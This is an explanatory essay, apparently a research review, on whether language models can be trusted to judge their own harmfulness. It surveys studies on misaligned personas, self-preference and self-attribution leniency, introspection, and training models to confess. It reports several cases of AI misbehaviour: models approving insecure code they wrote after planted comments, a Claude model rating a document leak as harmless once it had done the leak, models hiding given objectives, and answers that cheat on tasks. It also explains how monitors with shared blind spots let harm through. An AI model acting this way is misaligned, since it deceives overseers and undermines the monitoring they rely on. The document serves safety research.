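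The copies also predicted the harmfulness score their answers would receive, either before answering or after seeing the answer. All of them overestimated the harmfulness of their harmless answers and underestimated that of their harmful ones. This could reflect a distorted view of harm, but a copy that knew nothing about its answers would produce the same pattern. Suppose it always predicts a score of 3. Its errors are then

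3 − 1 = +2 for an answer that scores 1

3 − 5 = −2 for an answer that scores 5

This pull towards the middle is a form of regression to the mean. According to the study, its results cannot rule out this explanation. Seeing the answer made the predictions only slightly more accurate. The copies made the same kind of errors when they rated other models' answers, so the problem does not seem specific to self-evaluation. The coherent and inverted copies performed similarly, so this test does not support the division between them.

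### What near-right angles can show

The study's preliminary analysis of activations might explain how a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour. In every Qwen copy, the direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates self-ratings on the misaligned side from those on the aligned side.

When two directions are orthogonal, moving an activation along one does not change its score on the other. In the toy model, a push of (2, 0) along the direction for harmful behaviour changes the score on the self-assessment direction, (0, 1), by

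2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures harmful behaviour and the second measures self-assessment. Training on legal advice might shift activations by (2, 0), which makes the answers more harmful without changing the self-rating. Training on financial advice might shift them by (2, 1), which changes both. Orthogonal directions are therefore consistent with a model encoding behaviour and self-assessment independently, so that different training data can change one or both.

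Nearly orthogonal directions do not prove that the representations are separate. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, random directions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of typically about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. The directions were nearly orthogonal in the coherent copies as well, so the angle alone cannot explain why self-description followed behaviour in some copies and not in others. Later layers can also combine the information in two directions even if they are exactly orthogonal.

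The two directions also came from very different texts. The harmful answers were replies to open questions, while many self-ratings were a single word or number. The researchers averaged activations over the whole answer, so the self-assessment direction may partly reflect the difference between writing "good" and writing "evil". This could explain why probes trained on one task did not transfer reliably to the other. Otherwise, that result would be better evidence of separate representations than the angle between the two directions.

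The study has more direct evidence that a model's self-description can change separately from how often it gives harmful answers. The researchers trained some copies first on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. These copies rated themselves as more misaligned than copies trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often. This evidence is still behavioural and does not test whether the two directions work independently.

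### Describing oneself in character

A model may describe itself accurately without inspecting its own activations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, chatbot users mostly interact with this character.

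On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. One way to write this is

weight of a character = prior probability × probability that the character would give this answer

Suppose the Assistant is initially a helpful expert with probability 0.99 and a malicious adviser with probability 0.01. The expert gives a certain piece of dangerous medical advice with probability 0.001, and the malicious adviser with probability 0.5. After training on that advice, the weights are

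helpful expert: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

malicious adviser: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The malicious adviser now accounts for 0.005 / 0.00599, or about 83 percent of the total. A malicious adviser would also be harmful on other subjects, so bad medical advice can cause misbehaviour far outside medicine. The features for morally questionable characters that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o fit this account.

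In one experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested. These models did not become broadly misaligned, unlike models trained on essentially the same code without such a request. A helpful programmer might well write insecure code on request, so the requested examples do not suggest a malicious character.

When asked whether it is harmful, a model trained on bad medical advice can answer correctly by staying in character, because a malicious adviser might describe itself as harmful. The model can do this without access to its activations or a record of its earlier answers. Marks and colleagues give examples of self-descriptions that cannot have come from accurate introspection. In one of them, a Claude model in charge of a vending machine promised a customer a personal delivery and described the blazer and tie it supposedly had on. Other self-descriptions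 may still depend on information about the model itself.

The Qwen copies also seem to have chosen between answers more by staying in character than by recognizing their own output. In many cases, the coherent copies identified the harmful answer as their own even though they had written the harmless one, as one would expect if they were picking the answer that suits a harmful assistant.

The persona selection model explains the inverted copies less well. Training on legal advice could select a dishonest character who claims to be harmless, or a well-meaning but incompetent one who believes it. Either would fit the results, but the persona selection model does not predict which datasets produce a coherent character. Because it can explain both outcomes afterwards, neither gives it much support. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

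### Recognising and preferring one's own writing

Research on how ordinary models judge their own work began with less harmful material. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat summarise news articles. They then gave each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked which one it had written or which was better.

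GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90 percent accurate. But when shown a single summary, GPT-4 rarely identified it as its own, even when it was.

All three models also favoured their own summaries. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3, and the two numbers would add up to 1. The real sums exceeded 1, so the models favoured their own work in at least some of the same comparisons. This does not show that they preferred worse summaries, because each model may write and judge by its own standards. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality to check this against.

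The researchers' main finding is that the more accurately a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. To check for side effects of fine-tuning, they also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and the same relationship held for these models. They consider this evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes preference.

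A more direct test of the causal claim was to label each summary with its source and then swap the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these models on the other set, or for Llama 2 generally.

Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and Llama 2's in 89 percent. The researchers averaged over both orders, but Llama 2 seems to have chosen mostly by position rather than content.

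### Rating the same action as one's own

Researchers can rule out differences in quality by asking a model to rate identical text in different settings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In one setting, proposed code appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it in the same reply.

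For repairs to real software, automatic tests showed which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one:

| Setting | Model rates its own repairs | Model rates another model's repairs |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | – |
| After its previous reply | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | 0.99 |

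A score of 0.99 means the model ranks about 1 in 100 such pairs wrongly, and a score of 0.89 means about 11 in 100. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty repairs. The model could tell working repairs from faulty ones in a new conversation, so a lack of skill does not explain why it judged its own repairs less accurately.

The last column is a control for whether asking for a rating as a follow-up makes models more generous to any code. In this comparison, which involved GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, it did not make them more generous to another model's code. The leniency was usually strongest when a model had actually written what it was rating. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' code may therefore expect a score of 0.99 and get 0.89 when the monitor checks its own code.

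The effect also appeared when the code or action was harmful. In one experiment, comments planted in the software led models to write insecure code, which they were then five times more likely to approve when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them. The opposite pattern was five to ten times less common.

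Simply telling a model that it had written the insecure code had little effect on its ratings. The averages typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whichever author the prompt named. This seems to conflict with what Panickssery and colleagues found when they swapped the labels, but a label may matter more when a model chooses between two similar summaries than when it rates code with an obvious security flaw.

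Presenting a text as a model's own can make the model judge it more leniently or more harshly. Khullar and colleagues also inserted essays into the models' previous replies, though the models had not written them, and asked the models how harmful the essays were. Three of the ten models became more lenient on average, with the largest shift, 0.74 points, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other seven became harsher, including Gemma 3 27B, which shifted by 2.42 points.

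More reasoning did not reliably remove the leniency in Claude Sonnet 4, the model tested for this. The cause of the leniency is still unknown because Khullar and colleagues studied ratings, not activations. The harm signal may be weaker when the text is the model's own, or it may be equally strong but affect the rating less. Measuring a harmfulness direction while a model rates the same action, both when it is the model's own and when it is not, could distinguish these explanations.

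## What consistency does and does not say about trusting self-evaluation

Despite such errors, developers have models judge their own work, both to train models and to measure their behaviour. Training a model on its own critiques goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The method replaces human labels of harmful answers with a model's judgements. People supply about ten written principles, called the constitution, and a few examples.

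In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the same model to explain what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they prompt it to rewrite the answer. They repeat the critique and rewrite with different principles, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. The researchers train another network on these choices to score answers, and use its scores as the reward for further training. Human raters preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels of harm.

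The first stage works only because the model's outputs conflict with its verdicts. If the model had judged its hacking advice by the same standard that allowed it to give that advice, it would have found nothing to correct. So the method starts with an inconsistent model and is meant to make it consistent. The prompt also partly steers the critique, because asking for "specific ways" in which the answer is harmful implies that something is wrong with it.

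Bai and colleagues tested whether models could judge without that hint. On 221 pairs of answers from earlier work, models picked the more helpful, honest and harmless one well over 90 percent of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. Reasoning step by step improved the larger models' choices. But the researchers also require the supervising model to remain aligned with what its developers intend, which no such test can guarantee for later models.

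### Models that measure their own work

Anthropic now also uses its models' judgement to track its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on Slack messages and other internal records and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

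Anthropic's models made these ratings. A rater that overstates Claude's contribution would inflate the 26 percent figure, but a constant bias would not easily explain such a steep rise. A change of rater between February and August could distort both the figure and the rise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks of such measurements.

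The people responsible for Claude's actions also rely on automated checks. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents, or models working on tasks by themselves, were active at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The low rate of blocked decisions is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and the rate doesn't measure how much it misses.

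An outside evaluation doesn't depend on the developer's models in the same way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's analysis found that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This measures speed rather than Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't confirm the 26 percent. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't fully check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

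### The argument from consistency to trust

The case for trusting a consistent model's self-evaluation rests on two premises:

1. A verdict tells us about a model's conduct if the standard the model applies in judging also governs how it acts.
2. Shared representations, or steady agreement between verdicts and outputs, are evidence that one standard governs both.

If both are true, evidence of consistency is a reason to trust what the model says about itself.

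Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it implies less than it may seem to. Suppose a model wrongly treats a dangerous dose of a drug as safe. It writes the dose into a leaflet for patients and approves the leaflet when someone asks it to check. The model uses the same standard both times, so its approval correctly predicts that it would write the same dose again, but is no evidence that the dose is safe.

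Consistency makes a model's errors easier to find. A pharmacist could ask the model about a hundred doses, compare the answers with a reference book and learn which mistakes its leaflets will contain. This wouldn't work if the model's test answers were unrelated to its leaflets. But the pharmacist needs the reference book, so the trust comes from checking the model against an outside source.

Many of the models in the harm studies do not meet the condition in premise 1 anyway, because they fulfilled requests they recognised as harmful.

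Premise 2 covers two kinds of evidence, shared representations and shared control. Shared representations are weak support if they amount only to shared information. Shared control is better support because it suggests that judging and acting share part of the standard.

How much agreement proves depends on how likely it would be without a common standard. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, then after a model passes a consistency test

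probability of a common standard = a / (a + b)

where a is the chance of passing with a common standard and b is the chance of passing without one. Take some invented numbers. On plainly harmful requests, a might be 0.95 and b 0.80, because safety training can teach two separate skills to give matching answers. The probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.95 / 1.75, or 0.54. On requests unlike anything in the training data, two separate skills would agree less often. If b is 0.30, the probability rises to 0.95 / 1.25, or 0.76. Training that rewards agreement directly, as SDGO does, pushes b up and makes later agreement less informative.

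Staying in character also raises b, because it can make a model's self-description match its behaviour without any introspection. Such a self-description could still predict behaviour if the same character does the describing and the acting, but the inverted personas' self-descriptions do not, so a monitor that relied on them would pass harmful models as safe. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* describes direct tests of behaviour as more reliable, but these need repetition too, because every model tested in the paper gave harmful answers to more questions in ten attempts than in one.

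### Reporting values and catching errors

Self-evaluation can serve as a report of a model's values or as a check on its outputs. If the model judges harm and generates text with the same representations, the report is more accurate because the judgement depends on what drives the model's behaviour. But sharing representations can also make the check useless, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the generator.

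Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs and 100 of them, or 10 percent, are harmful. A judge whose errors are independent of the model's misses 10 percent of the harmful ones, so 10 get through, which is 1 percent of all outputs. If the judge instead shares every blind spot with the generator, all 100 get through. Most real cases would fall somewhere between:

harmful outputs that pass = h × (s + (1 − s) × m)

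Here h is the share of outputs that are harmful, s is the share of those that fall into a common blind spot, and m is the share of the rest that the judge misses. With h and m both at 10 percent, the result is:

| Harmful outputs in a common blind spot | Share of all outputs that are harmful and pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a small overlap nearly doubles the harm that gets through. A developer who tests the judge on another model's outputs will not notice this increase, because that test measures m but not s.

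Here, the worse judge gets the higher consistency score. If the independent judge never rejects a harmless output, it approves 900 harmless outputs and 10 harmful ones, so it agrees with the generator 91 percent of the time. The judge that shares all of the generator's blind spots agrees 100 percent of the time but catches none of the harmful outputs.

A model may represent a request as harmful but fulfil it because its tendency to refuse is too weak. A judge that uses the same representation can still catch that output, which is how a model in Constitutional AI can criticise its own hacking advice. The judge is unable to detect the harm only if the representation itself misses it. Karne's results on Gemma-4-31B-IT suggest that indirect wording causes some failures of this sort, since it weakened both the signal of harm and the tendency to refuse.

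The strongest reason to want a separate detector is that it could keep working when the generator is damaged. The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured survived fine-tuning that removed refusals, and Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama could still recognise harmful requests. But a separate detector can also deteriorate while the model's outputs look normal, and nobody would notice until the outputs went wrong too. Developers would therefore have to keep testing the detector on examples they already know to be harmful.

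Any result from a test may also fail to hold in use. Suppose a judge disagrees with human experts on 1 percent of cases. The chance that a test of 300 cases finds no disagreement is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so one such test in twenty would look perfect. At the scale of Anthropic's agents, which made more than a billion decisions in August, 1 percent is over 10 million. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, and models' stated values can change merely because a test lets them abstain. Sampling from real use and having people judge the samples would help with this, but that's the expensive work that self-evaluation was supposed to reduce.

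### Whether models have inside information

A model's account of itself would be more valuable if it contained information that an outside observer could not get. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such information by having models predict their own behaviour and each other's. In a typical question, a model had to say, without writing out any reasoning, what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals.

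Before fine-tuning, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent, so the gap remained.

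In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly followed the change, although this fine-tuning contained no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

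*Looking Inward* suggests that a model might predict the second letter of its answer by working through the answer internally and then picking out that letter. If so, prediction and behaviour share a mechanism, which helps the model report what it will write but can't provide an independent check on it. A model that simulated writing the drug leaflet would correctly predict the dose, but the simulation wouldn't reveal that the dose is dangerous.

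This would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't beat the simple guess when the answer was long, for example when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write. They also had no special insight into their own sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were correct 76.5 percent of the time. Predicting sycophancy is much more relevant to safety evaluation than predicting the second letter of an animal's name.

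Other researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two differ in training data or design. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to exclude such explanations and concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies. It also finds that this ability doesn't transfer straightforwardly between tasks, so a model that reports accurately on one kind of behaviour may not do so on another.

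### Noticing a change in one's own activations

A more direct test is to alter a model's activations and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) tried this on several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one example, he added a direction representing text in capital letters to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it processed a question about injected "thoughts". The model replied that it noticed an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the change.

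Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must change if the state changes, and must not come from reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just be pushed to say a certain word. His experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition. Even at the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20 percent of the time.

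In an experiment closer to self-evaluation, researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Opus 4.1's previous reply, and the model called it an accident. When they also added a "bread" direction to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own, and altering them can make it claim an output it did not choose.

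Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model must monitor itself to detect an injection. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections well enough to reproduce Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered "manipulated by text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish text manipulation from injection. The models may simply notice that something is odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models lack introspection altogether.

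Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model seemed to read its own moral judgements. A probe scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for ethical violations, and the model learned from examples to predict whether a new text would score high or low. An observer with no access to the activations could make the same predictions by noticing which texts describe bad behaviour. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on random labels, so that its scores no longer followed the ethics of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common answer.

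Even a correct report about an injection may need very little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations of one and asked which it was. The disturbance was large, four times the length of a typical activation. These are the results at different stages of training, where guessing would score 11.1 percent:

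| Stage | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A simple probe could partly locate the disturbance in an untrained network, so the information is easy to find. The model later learned to report the location, but its accuracy depended heavily on the test. After training, it dropped from 89.6 to 37.7 percent when Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0.

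A model that can detect a large artificial disturbance may also be far from able to detect errors in its own judgement of harm. The disturbance differs from the model's usual activity, but a distorted sense of harm learned in training would be part of that activity, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would miss it.

### Training models to admit misbehaviour

Developers can also train models to report honestly on themselves. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes. When questioned, the trained models also admitted to hidden objectives that the researchers had given them. Their answers almost always revealed whether they had such an objective and what it was, while models without this training revealed almost nothing. The method still worked when the researchers told the models to hide their objective and gave them a false one to offer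 instead.

The hidden objectives were in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The model could therefore read them, and the training only had to make it disclose them. A tendency that comes from fine-tuning, like the harmfulness of the model trained on legal advice, isn't written anywhere in the conversation. To disclose it, a model would need to detect it in its own behaviour or activations.

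OpenAI has trained models to add a confession after their main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the central idea as rewarding the confession for honesty separately from the answer's performance. If both shared one reward, an answer that cheats on a task might earn 1 and an honest confession might reduce that to 0, so training would favour cheating and keeping quiet. With separate rewards, admitting the cheating doesn't lower the answer's reward. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour, but judging their accuracy also requires the rate of false confessions.

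*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer and on when it reviews the answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves, whereas the other two methods train the same weights that produce the answers. The reporter has its own weights but still uses the main model's knowledge, so the method has some of the advantages of both separation and sharing.

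It may also have the main model's blind spots. Honesty training can stop a model from hiding harm it recognises, but even a perfectly honest model will approve harm it doesn't recognise. If half of all harmful outputs fall into a shared blind spot, as in the third row of the table of pass rates, a reporter that disclosed all the harm it recognised would still pass harmful outputs amounting to 5 percent of all outputs, compared with 1 percent for the independent judge.
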